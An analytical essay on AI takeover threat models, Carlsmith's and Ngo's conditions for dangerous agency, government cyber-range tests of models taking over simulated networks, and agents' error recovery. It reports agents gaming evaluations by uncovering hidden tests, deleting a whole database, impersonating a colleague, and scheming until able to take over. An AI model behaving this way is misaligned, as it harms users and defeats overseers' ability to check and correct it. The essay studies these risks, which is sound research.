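Another participant replied that this wouldn't test the final step. A model might not scheme at all while it has no chance of winning, and might have put off even thinking about it. Monitoring that caught every earlier scheme would then face its most important test when the model could really take over, and if it failed, nobody could improve it and try again. A different participant proposed that developers demonstrate now that they can get current models to behave safely almost every time on tasks within their abilities. This would include never deleting whole codebases and never lying in their written reasoning. Success would change this person's expectations, though probably not their overall view. The deletion of PocketOS's database shows that developers hadn't achieved this by 2026.

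Researchers have nevertheless become more hopeful about learning from mistakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that fewer now expect to have only one try, because progress has been more incremental than some feared. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve. This approach works best for AI that misbehaves whenever it sees a small advantage, because developers can catch it early. It would work much less well for AI that behaves perfectly until it is confident of winning, even if the AI took decades to become that powerful.

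## Does dangerous agency require several abilities at once?

To seize power at the right moment, an AI would have to understand what power could do for it, plan how to get it, and be skilled enough at something to succeed. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, treated these as separate conditions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. A planner also has strategic awareness if those models represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people reasonably well. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could say, about as well as a human could, what would happen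 if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

AlphaGo plans, but its models cover only the Go board, so it has no reason to stop anyone from switching it off. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request may not be planning in Carlsmith's sense, because it may not be choosing its words to promote any objective. It could also know a lot about power and still lack strategic awareness, which requires using that knowledge to make plans.

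Carlsmith counts a system as a planner, however it works inside, if it comes close enough to planning that people can predict its behavior by assuming that it plans. He points out that all complex thought consists of many simpler steps, so finding heuristics inside a system wouldn't settle whether it is a planner. A large enough bundle of heuristics could therefore meet his conditions without integrating, and the danger he describes doesn't depend on the threshold view.

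His conditions also don't require lasting goals or long projects, since a system can plan for a single action. But gaining and keeping power in the real world would probably take days or months of work, so it makes sense to add a fourth condition, that the system stays effective over long periods.

In 2021, Carlsmith thought there was about a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable by 2070 to build systems that combine advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. He also saw reasons why developers might not combine them. For example, translating languages and classifying proteins seemed to need neither planning nor strategic awareness. He deliberately defined advanced capability broadly enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening. He knew of no capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubted that one exists.

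### Ngo's six traits

Ngo had divided goal-directed agency more finely in 2020, into six traits that only partly overlap with these conditions.

| Ngo's trait | What the system does | Closest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world | Strategic awareness, which demands more |
| Planning | Considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | Agentic planning |
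| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | Agentic planning |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future | Long horizons |
| Coherence | Works as a unit toward the plan it judges best | None |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | Agentic planning, in part |

Ngo discusses intelligence separately, so capability isn't on the list. All six traits come in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. A GPS navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic is slightly consequentialist. A model trained only on abstract data could have a sophisticated picture of the world that leaves out the model itself. Even a system with all six traits wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, because a highly agentic AI might never seek power if its goal was to remain subordinate to people.

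Ngo argued that these traits have to develop in training and won't appear just because a system is intelligent. He thought AI that does scientific research might be easier to build than AI with anything like human goals and desires, because the skills that seem hardest to people are often the easiest for machines. But he also gave reasons to expect developers to train for agency. Systems that take the long-term effects of their actions into account do better in open-ended environments and are more useful to customers. If capability comes first and agency later, the combination could arrive quite suddenly.

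### The arithmetic of conjunction

The simplest way to model a job that needs several abilities at once is to assume they fail independently and multiply their success rates. If three abilities each work 50% of the time, all three work together 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If each works 90% of the time, all three work together about 73% of the time. Each ability's success rate has risen by a factor of 1.8, but the job's success rate has risen by a factor of almost six.

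Most of that improvement comes when the abilities are already high. Raising all three from 0.1 to 0.2 adds less than one percentage point to the success rate, while raising them from 0.9 to 1 adds 27 points. Requiring all three abilities at once therefore delays the rise in the success rate and then makes it steeper.

With only three abilities, though, the rise isn't very steep. Suppose every ability improves by 10 percentage points a year. If a job needs one ability, its success rate takes eight years to go from 10% to 90%. If it needs three equal abilities, the same rise takes five years, as each ability goes from 46% to 97%. Even with ten abilities, it takes about two years.

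The success rate can change faster when only one ability lags behind. Suppose two abilities have reached 0.95 and the third rises from 0.05 to 0.9. The success rate then rises from 0.045 to 0.81. Throughout, it is about 0.9 times the third ability, so if that ability takes ten years to improve, the success rate does too. Someone who had tested only the two strong abilities would be surprised by the result. But the sudden jump that the threshold view predicts happens only if the third ability improves quickly, and multiplying the abilities together doesn't imply that it will.

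The model assumes that the abilities fail independently. If three abilities at 0.5 tend to work on the same easy jobs, they could succeed together as much as half the time. If they fail on different jobs, they might never succeed together. The example with a lagging ability depends much less on this assumption, because its success rate can't be above 0.05 at the start or below 0.8 at the end, however the failures overlap.

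It matters more whether something else can substitute for the missing ability. Suppose a person or another program can supply the third ability half the time when it fails. As that ability improves, the success rate then rises from 0.47 to 0.86, instead of from 0.045 to 0.81. Much of the jump disappears because the system was already useful before it had the third ability.

### Simulated company networks

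The best evidence on how such combinations develop comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and has models try to take them over without human help. To succeed, a model needs technical skill, planning, and the persistence to carry out many steps in sequence.

The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But models had been getting further through it for more than a year. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February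 2026, and finds that each generation did better than the last with the same budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Finished the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | Never |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | Never |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100 million | 16 | Never |
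| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts |

Mythos completed 38% more steps than Opus 4.6, which was enough to raise full completions from 0 to 3 in 10 attempts. So full completions appeared suddenly even though progress through the steps was gradual. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3.

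Counting steps may make the progress look smoother than it was, because some steps are much harder than others. The best run by any of the seven earlier models completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total. But those steps represented only about 6 hours (43%) of the 14 that the researchers then thought an expert would need. AISI also found that Mythos and GPT-5.5 did substantially better on its shorter cyber tasks than expected from earlier trends. It couldn't tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

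AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best models of early 2026 averaged fewer than two steps. The first version of Mythos couldn't finish it either, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. Tests that need several abilities often have this problem, because failure at one can hide how good a system is at the others. The later version of Mythos completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

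### From never to every time

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no weak route planted for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes don't prove that a model never fails, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

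The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automated security controls but no security team watching it and responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. These conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies, but they don't explain the difference between Sol and the Astra models. However, AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

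Sol's failures on Zero Energy don't mean that it had none of the necessary abilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, compares Sol with GPT-6 Astra on tests that give a more graded picture. On a set of complete attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On challenges that require finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at medium, and from 17% to 39% at hard. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. These gains are large, but Sol already succeeded some of the time at every level below the most difficult, and GPT-6 Astra still often failed.

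Sol did about equally badly at the easy, medium and hard levels, which could mean that something other than technical difficulty was limiting it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports this explanation, since it found that Sol struggled to coordinate attacks and got worse when a task required consistent reasoning for a long time. Sol also had trouble with well-secured targets. Zero Energy tests all of these weaknesses together, so moderate improvements in each could greatly increase the completion rate. But GPT-6 Astra did better at the hard level than at medium, so the levels may not be a very reliable guide to what models find difficult.

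The completion rate also can't show further progress once a model succeeds every time. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Completion rates alone would show a jump from Sol to GPT-6 Astra and then no improvement.

One finding fits the threshold view better. Both Astra models tested their own hypotheses about the network and built or repaired tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. A general planner might well do this when its usual habits don't work. But AISI's earlier ranges had planted routes, so models had less need to experiment. Sol had the same reason to experiment, so the new range's design probably isn't the whole explanation.

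### Do the abilities improve separately?

The ranges also provide some evidence about the assumptions behind the arithmetic. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on tasks that each test a narrow skill. On the range The Last Ones, it kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled at about the level of the older Opus 4.5. Similarly, DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

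This suggests that sustaining an attack takes something that tests of separate skills don't measure. AISI is cautious about the comparison because it has only a few ranges, and because a stall could mean that a model either lacks the skill for a particular step or can't keep planning for long enough. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes the same gap more directly. Models often do well at individual tasks, such as writing code or analyzing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or correct their own errors.

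Separate abilities can still improve at the same time. AISI thinks cyber skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If the same training improves all the abilities together, developers will rarely have a system with every ability except one. The success rate should then rise late and fairly steeply but without a sudden jump, as it does with three equal abilities.

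The rise is even more gradual because other resources can substitute for a missing ability. On AISI's early ranges, giving a model ten times as many tokens increased its progress by up to 59%, with no sign of a limit. The person running the model needed no special expertise to do this, so money can partly make up for a lack of skill. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that tests with small budgets can therefore underestimate recent models. Models can also use each other's work. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organization RAND, reports that one model saved time and money by building on the progress another model had made in attacking the same system.

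A model can't make up for every missing ability by using more tokens. If it doesn't notice that its plan has failed, it may use the extra tokens to continue the same plan. The assumption that abilities can't substitute for each other is therefore too strong for technical skill, but may be closer to the truth for judgment about what to do next.

### How close current systems are

The Astra models come closest to advanced capability in hacking. OpenAI gives its highest risk rating, Critical, to a model that can devise and carry out new attacks on well-secured targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. A model can also qualify by finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help. OpenAI has given GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI says its own results support the rating. Carlsmith sets a higher standard, which requires a model to outperform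 the best humans and automate the work almost completely. Zero Energy didn't compare the models with human experts or include a human defense team, and GPT-6 Astra failed Irregular's hardest challenges.

Capability also varies between subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol as High, one level below Critical, for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, but below High for AI self-improvement. An AI with uneven abilities could still meet Carlsmith's condition by being exceptionally good at a single powerful task.

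Current agents clearly meet the condition for agentic planning on some tasks. Carlsmith already counted AlphaZero and MuZero as planners in 2021, but language-model agents can plan in many more settings and start from a goal stated in ordinary English. They can also now work long enough to carry out serious projects. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run lasted more than 15 hours, and it must have recovered from many mistakes. This doesn't show that an agent could keep a project going for months, especially if people were trying to stop it.

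The evidence on strategic awareness is much thinner. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats situational awareness, which means that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use, as a precondition for strategic awareness. The nonprofit METR (2026) found some behavior that hints at such awareness when it tested Sol on software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, for example by uncovering hidden tests or extracting an expected answer. The results depended so much on how METR counted these attempts that it was hard to say how long a task Sol could complete.

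To cheat in this way, a model needs at least some grasp of how people will score its work. But it could have learned to look for hidden answers as a habit, just as it learned to run tests before submitting code. Either way, it need not have considered what it could gain from power over people. The same is true of the agent in the Hugging Face break-in, which was trying to do well on a benchmark.

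If one ability arrives last and improves quickly, it could plausibly be strategic awareness. Language models are already trained on a great deal of text about power, computing and how companies shut down software. They may only have to start using this knowledge in their own plans, which could take much less training than acquiring it did. Strategic awareness could also grow gradually, starting with an agent that recognizes that it needs more computing power to finish a job and considers how to get it. The cyber ranges can't distinguish these possibilities, because AISI gives the models the goal of taking over the network.

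## Can error recovery remove the limit on how long an agent can work?

If an agent needs days or months to gain power, every extra hour is another chance to make a mistake that ruins the project, which limits how long it can work. An agent that repaired all its own mistakes wouldn't have this limit. If agents acquired that ability suddenly, they could go from jobs of a few hours to jobs of any length. Whether this could happen depends on how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer, and on how much repairing mistakes raises them.

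### A half-life for agents

In the simplest model, an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long the work would take a human. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) to explain the results of METR's tests of agents on software and research tasks.

The hazard rate, λ, is the chance of fatal failure in the next unit of the task, given success so far. Suppose we divide a task of length t into n short pieces, each with a λt/n chance of failure. The agent gets through all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches

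S(t) = exp(−λt).

The agent's 50% horizon is the length at which S(t) is 0.5, or 0.693/λ. Its 80% horizon is 0.223/λ, which is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of a little over three hours and a 99% horizon of about nine minutes. METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in its tests. Their ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data.

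Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so an agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent that has worked for nine hours without a fatal mistake is as likely to make one in the tenth hour as it was in the first. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

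Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. Their success rate fell to about 50% at an hour and a half, so it should have been around 6% at 12 hours, but it was above 20%. Perhaps humans are better at correcting their mistakes. But Ord noted that the data came from people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

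### What repairs buy

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, and any wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of success falls below half at 69 steps, since 0.99⁶⁹ is just under 0.5. If the agent repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do any harm, only 0.01 × (1 − r) of its steps are fatal, and its chance of success falls to half at about 69 ÷ (1 − r) steps.

| Share of errors repaired (r) | 50% horizon in steps |
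|---|---|
| 0 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 138 |
| 0.9 | 693 |
| 0.99 | 6,931 |
| 1 | No limit |

Halving the share of errors that the agent misses always doubles the horizon, so there is no jump on the way to the last row, even though that row looks like a threshold. If each new model misses half as many errors as the one before, the horizon keeps doubling but never becomes infinite.

Progress would look more sudden if r rose at a steady rate. If r started at zero and rose by 0.1 a year, the horizon would take five years to double, then grow fivefold in the next four, and become infinite a year later. A steady rise seems unlikely, because the last errors are probably the hardest to find. Better models also don't automatically fix a larger share of their errors. In a comparison described in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and fixed 26.8% of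 its own errors, while the strongest model was right 94% of the time and fixed 16.7%. The strongest model still had far fewer errors left.

Measured repair rates for small models are low. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks that require many rounds of tool use, with a stronger model judging the results. Qwen3-8B later recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps. In the example above, that repair rate would raise the horizon only from 69 steps to 85.

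Agents also fail to act on errors they have noticed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 1,122 runs in which an agent had made a mistake. In about 70% of them, the agent did not recover and solve the task. The agent noted the first error in its reasoning in more than 60% of the runs, but in 73% it kept acting without correcting the error.

### When errors breed errors

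A mistake is often neither repaired nor fatal at first, although the discussion so far has treated every mistake as one or the other. If an agent migrating a database writes a wrong assumption in its notes, it may copy the wrong table, write a faulty test for that table, and then trust the test.

Suppose each unrepaired mistake causes b more on average, and the agent repairs a fraction r of mistakes before they can cause others. Each mistake then directly causes an average of b(1 − r) new ones. If this number is below 1, each original mistake leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − b(1 − r)) mistakes in total, including itself. If it is above 1, mistakes can multiply until the agent can no longer make progress.

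If b is 2, the critical repair rate is 50%. An agent that repairs 60% of its mistakes ends up with an average of five mistakes in total for each original one. An agent that repairs 40% has 1.2 times as many mistakes each round as in the last, so they double about every four rounds. The 50% rate is a real critical point, and an agent can pass it while still missing almost half its mistakes. If no single bug is fatal, an agent above the critical rate could maintain a codebase indefinitely with a roughly constant number of bugs. Below that rate, the bugs would eventually make the code unusable.

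Even so, the horizon lengthens as the repair rate approaches the critical rate, rather than jumping from short to unlimited. Mistakes double about every 7 rounds at a repair rate of 45%, and about every 35 rounds at 49%. A test that lasted only a few rounds would show little difference between agents with repair rates of 49% and 51%.

Some evidence suggests that current agents have sharp limits of this kind. *World Model Science* (2026) finds that errors in an agent's picture of its environment come in cascades, most of them small but a few very large. The cascade sizes follow a power law, as they would near the critical point in this model, although the study also finds that the spread of errors stays bounded. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) tested agents in three controlled environments while making the tasks structurally more demanding. Success stayed high, then collapsed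 within a narrow range of difficulty, whereas it should decline steadily if errors simply accumulate.

A different model showed the same pattern, but its performance collapsed at a different difficulty. A slightly better model could therefore go from failing at a particular task to doing it reliably. But this doesn't imply a jump in general ability, because if the difficulty at which performance collapses rises slowly from model to model, agents will still become able to do new tasks a few at a time.

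### Does an agent get safer as it works?

The constant-hazard model also assumes that an agent's risk of failure never changes during a task. Gus Hamilton dropped this assumption and fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ).

When κ is 1, this is Ord's original model, with a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord reports that Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with most values near 0.6. Hamilton's own range for leading models is 0.6 to 0.9, and his estimate for humans is 0.37. Better models had a lower λ, which lengthens their horizons by the same factor at every success rate, but κ had hardly changed over the years. These results persuaded Ord that agents probably don't have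 a constant hazard rate.

Suppose three workers all have a 50% horizon of one hour but different values of κ. Each worker's chance of succeeding at a task that takes t hours is 0.5^(t^κ).

| κ | Success on a 1-minute task | 80% horizon | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 99% | 19 minutes | 0.0015% |
| 0.6 (typical model) | 94% | 9 minutes | 2.6% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 86% | 3 minutes | 14% |

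The worker with the human value of κ is the least reliable on short tasks but by far the most likely to finish a long one. If κ measured how well an agent recovers, a sudden improvement in recovery might appear as a sudden fall in κ. Ord expected to see this in Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. But its κ was similar to that of other models, while its λ was close to the human value. This puzzled Ord, who thought noise in the limited data might explain it.

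It also isn't clear that the Weibull curve is the right one. METR uses a log-logistic curve, which fits slightly better. The two nearly agree around the 50% horizon, where most of the useful data is, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve does. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he considers the 99% horizon deeply uncertain.

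A more serious problem is that κ may carry no information about what happens during a task. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks, on which it has a 10% chance of failing each hour, and 100 hard tasks, on which it has a 90% chance. In the first hour, 100 of the 200 attempts fail, or 50%. That leaves 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones. Of these remaining attempts, 18% fail in the second hour, and 11% of those still left fail in the third. The overall hazard rate falls steeply because the hard tasks drop out first, even though the agent's hourly chance of failing on any particular task stays the same.

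Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this ambiguity is general. If tasks differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated attempts at the same tasks can help separate these possibilities because they reveal how much the tasks differ. When Zhao applied this method to METR's data, none of the main analyses showed that the hazard rate falls within tasks, and they suggested that it rises for several leading models.

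But this result holds only if the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this by giving models 100 chains of simple arithmetic and running each eight times at each of two lengths. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The main cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger effect on longer chains. So we can't tell from METR's data what happens within a task, and can't yet conclude that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

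Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the problem as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value. The model's error rate returned to about its level on the short problem. Some of the risk in long tasks may therefore come from how much the model has to keep track of, and restarting from a checked result could remove that part of the risk.

### Models misled by their own mistakes

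An agent's earlier errors stay in its context as it works. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of these errors in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

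Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without reasoning in writing, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, although the turns didn't get harder.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even though they were scored only on whether they added the next number correctly to their current total. Larger models were no less vulnerable. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation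 of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

Written reasoning removed the effect. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, they were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, could do more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet could do 432 and GPT-5 could do 2,176.

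This is some of the best evidence that a change in how models work can greatly lengthen their horizons. But the models avoided the influence of old mistakes rather than repairing them, and their reasoning never referred back to their earlier answers. When Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total at every turn, Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks used up their context window and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

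### When a second look helps

Checking can do harm as well as good, because a model may change a right answer to a wrong one. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, describe this with two rates. The error correction rate (ECR) is the share of wrong answers that the model fixes, and the error introduction rate (EIR) is the share of right answers that it spoils. If Acc is the model's accuracy before it checks, then checking helps when (1 − Acc) × ECR is greater than Acc × EIR, or

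ECR ÷ EIR > Acc ÷ (1 − Acc).

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same rule and points out how quickly it becomes more demanding as accuracy rises. A model that is right 75% of the time has to fix wrong answers at more than 3 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95% accuracy the ratio has to be above 19, and at 99% above 99. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly, which left only nine mistakes to fix. After it reviewed its answers, its score fell to 183.

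Liu and Meng tested seven models on mathematics and commonsense questions. Only OpenAI's o3-mini improved much when it checked its own answers, gaining 3.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points, o4-mini broke even, and the others, including GPT-5, got worse. The three models that didn't get worse each changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. For GPT-4o-mini, a prompt to verify its answer first cut that rate from 2% to zero, which turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. Getting models to fix more of their errors was harder, and Liu and Meng think it probably requires changes in training.

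Repeated checking doesn't solve the problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that each round closes the same fraction of the gap between a model's accuracy and a ceiling. If the share of wrong answers fixed (ECR) and the share of right answers spoiled (EIR) stay constant from round to round, the ceiling is ECR ÷ (ECR + EIR). *AMTFV* (2026), a method that checks mathematical answers with software tools, fixed 18.4% of wrong answers and spoiled 2.8% of right ones. At those rates, accuracy would level off at about 87%, however often the model checked.

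The same trade-off applies to an agent's horizon. The agent that repairs 90% of its errors has a horizon of 693 steps only if it never spoils a correct step. If it spoils one in 1,000, the horizon falls to about 348 steps. If it spoils one in 100, the horizon falls to about 63, which is shorter than if it had never checked its work.

In most of these experiments, models checked answers without new information, but working agents can often run their code and see what happens. This should help them find errors without raising false alarms. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models solved reasoning problems by writing logic programs, and their average accuracy rose from 54.6% to 78.0% when they could revise the programs. Error recovery will therefore probably improve first where the environment gives quick and reliable feedback, as in much of software, and more slowly elsewhere.

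### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how far correction can go under ideal conditions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, single models had gone wrong within a few hundred moves.

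Meyerson and colleagues had fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, choose each move. Each copy received only the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were signs of confusion. It kept collecting answers until one had three more votes than any other. It completed the puzzle without error.

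Suppose each copy is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer for it to give. If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the right one wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k).

If p is 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all million moves, and a lead of four gives about 99%. Each additional vote in the lead allows a task about 99 times as long with the same reliability, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

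This system has a real threshold at a p of 0.5. Enough votes can make a task of any length reliable if p is above 0.5, but more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win if p is below it. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) finds similar behavior using the theory of error-correcting codes, in which reliable checks can reduce errors to almost nothing. But p has to be above 0.5 on every step, not just on average, and a single move on which most copies make the same mistake would ruin the solution. Almost all the errors in the experiment seemed independent, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

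Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where a majority vote at each turn improved Gemma3's performance only slightly. The puzzle system may have done better partly because its copies never saw a long history of earlier answers. It also relied on people to divide the task into tiny steps and supply a strategy that works, which is the hardest part of many real projects.

The result shows that an agent's horizon can jump by a factor of thousands without any change to the model inside it. This jump in effective capability came from dividing the work into parts so small that no copy of the model had to plan anything, whereas the threshold view predicts a jump that occurs when abilities integrate into a general planner.

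### Must a general AI have an unlimited horizon?

Some forecasters argue that horizons will eventually have to grow faster than exponentially. A general AI should be able to do any task a human can, with a success rate of, say, 80%. If this includes tasks of every length, its 80% horizon is infinite. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate always stays finite, so growth must speed up before AI becomes fully general.

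The argument is weakest in assuming that humans can do tasks of every length. People in METR's data succeeded only about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so an AI that exactly matched them would also have a finite horizon. Humanity completes projects that take decades by using organizations that check people's work and replace those who leave.

The usual reply is that some errors cannot be undone. A more intelligent AI might completely overcome the added difficulty that long tasks often bring, but those tasks would still contain more chances for an accident. If every hour brings even a tiny fixed chance of an accident that nobody can undo, the probability of success approaches zero as the task gets longer. It also approaches zero on the Weibull curve for any κ above zero. A worker with a 50% horizon of one hour and the human κ of 0.37 would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of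 completing a task of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

This reply is right about any agent whose level of care is fixed, but an agent could become more careful as it works. Suppose its risk of fatal failure is 10% in the first hour and halves every hour after that. Its chance of never failing is then about 81%, however long it works. In the Weibull model, the risk falls too slowly to keep that chance above zero. But a voting system could reduce the risk fast enough by increasing the lead that an answer needs in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps completed. An unlimited horizon is therefore possible in principle without perfect error correction, if the errors are independent and the system catches them before they do permanent damage.

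Real work often doesn't meet the second condition. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did most of its damage with one command. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to get information from a colleague, Alex Turner, through a company's chat system. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory wouldn't have restored the account's name.

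Saving the environment along with the agent's memory can make more errors recoverable. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and lets an agent return to an earlier point with information about what went wrong. The system increased success rates on long engineering tasks, but it can only restore an environment that it controls, so it can't undo a sent email or a payment.

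Returning to an earlier point also doesn't help if the agent then repeats its mistake. Wang and colleagues had Claude analyze 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and found that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in only 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. In 72% of the runs, the agents saw or wrote something that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

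Because Wang and colleagues studied only failures, we can't tell from these figures how often agents recover. But the figures suggest that agents already have much of the information they need to repair their errors. If training taught them a general ability to use it, repair rates could rise quickly in many kinds of work at once. This is the most plausible way recovery could produce something like a threshold, though the horizon would probably still be finite.

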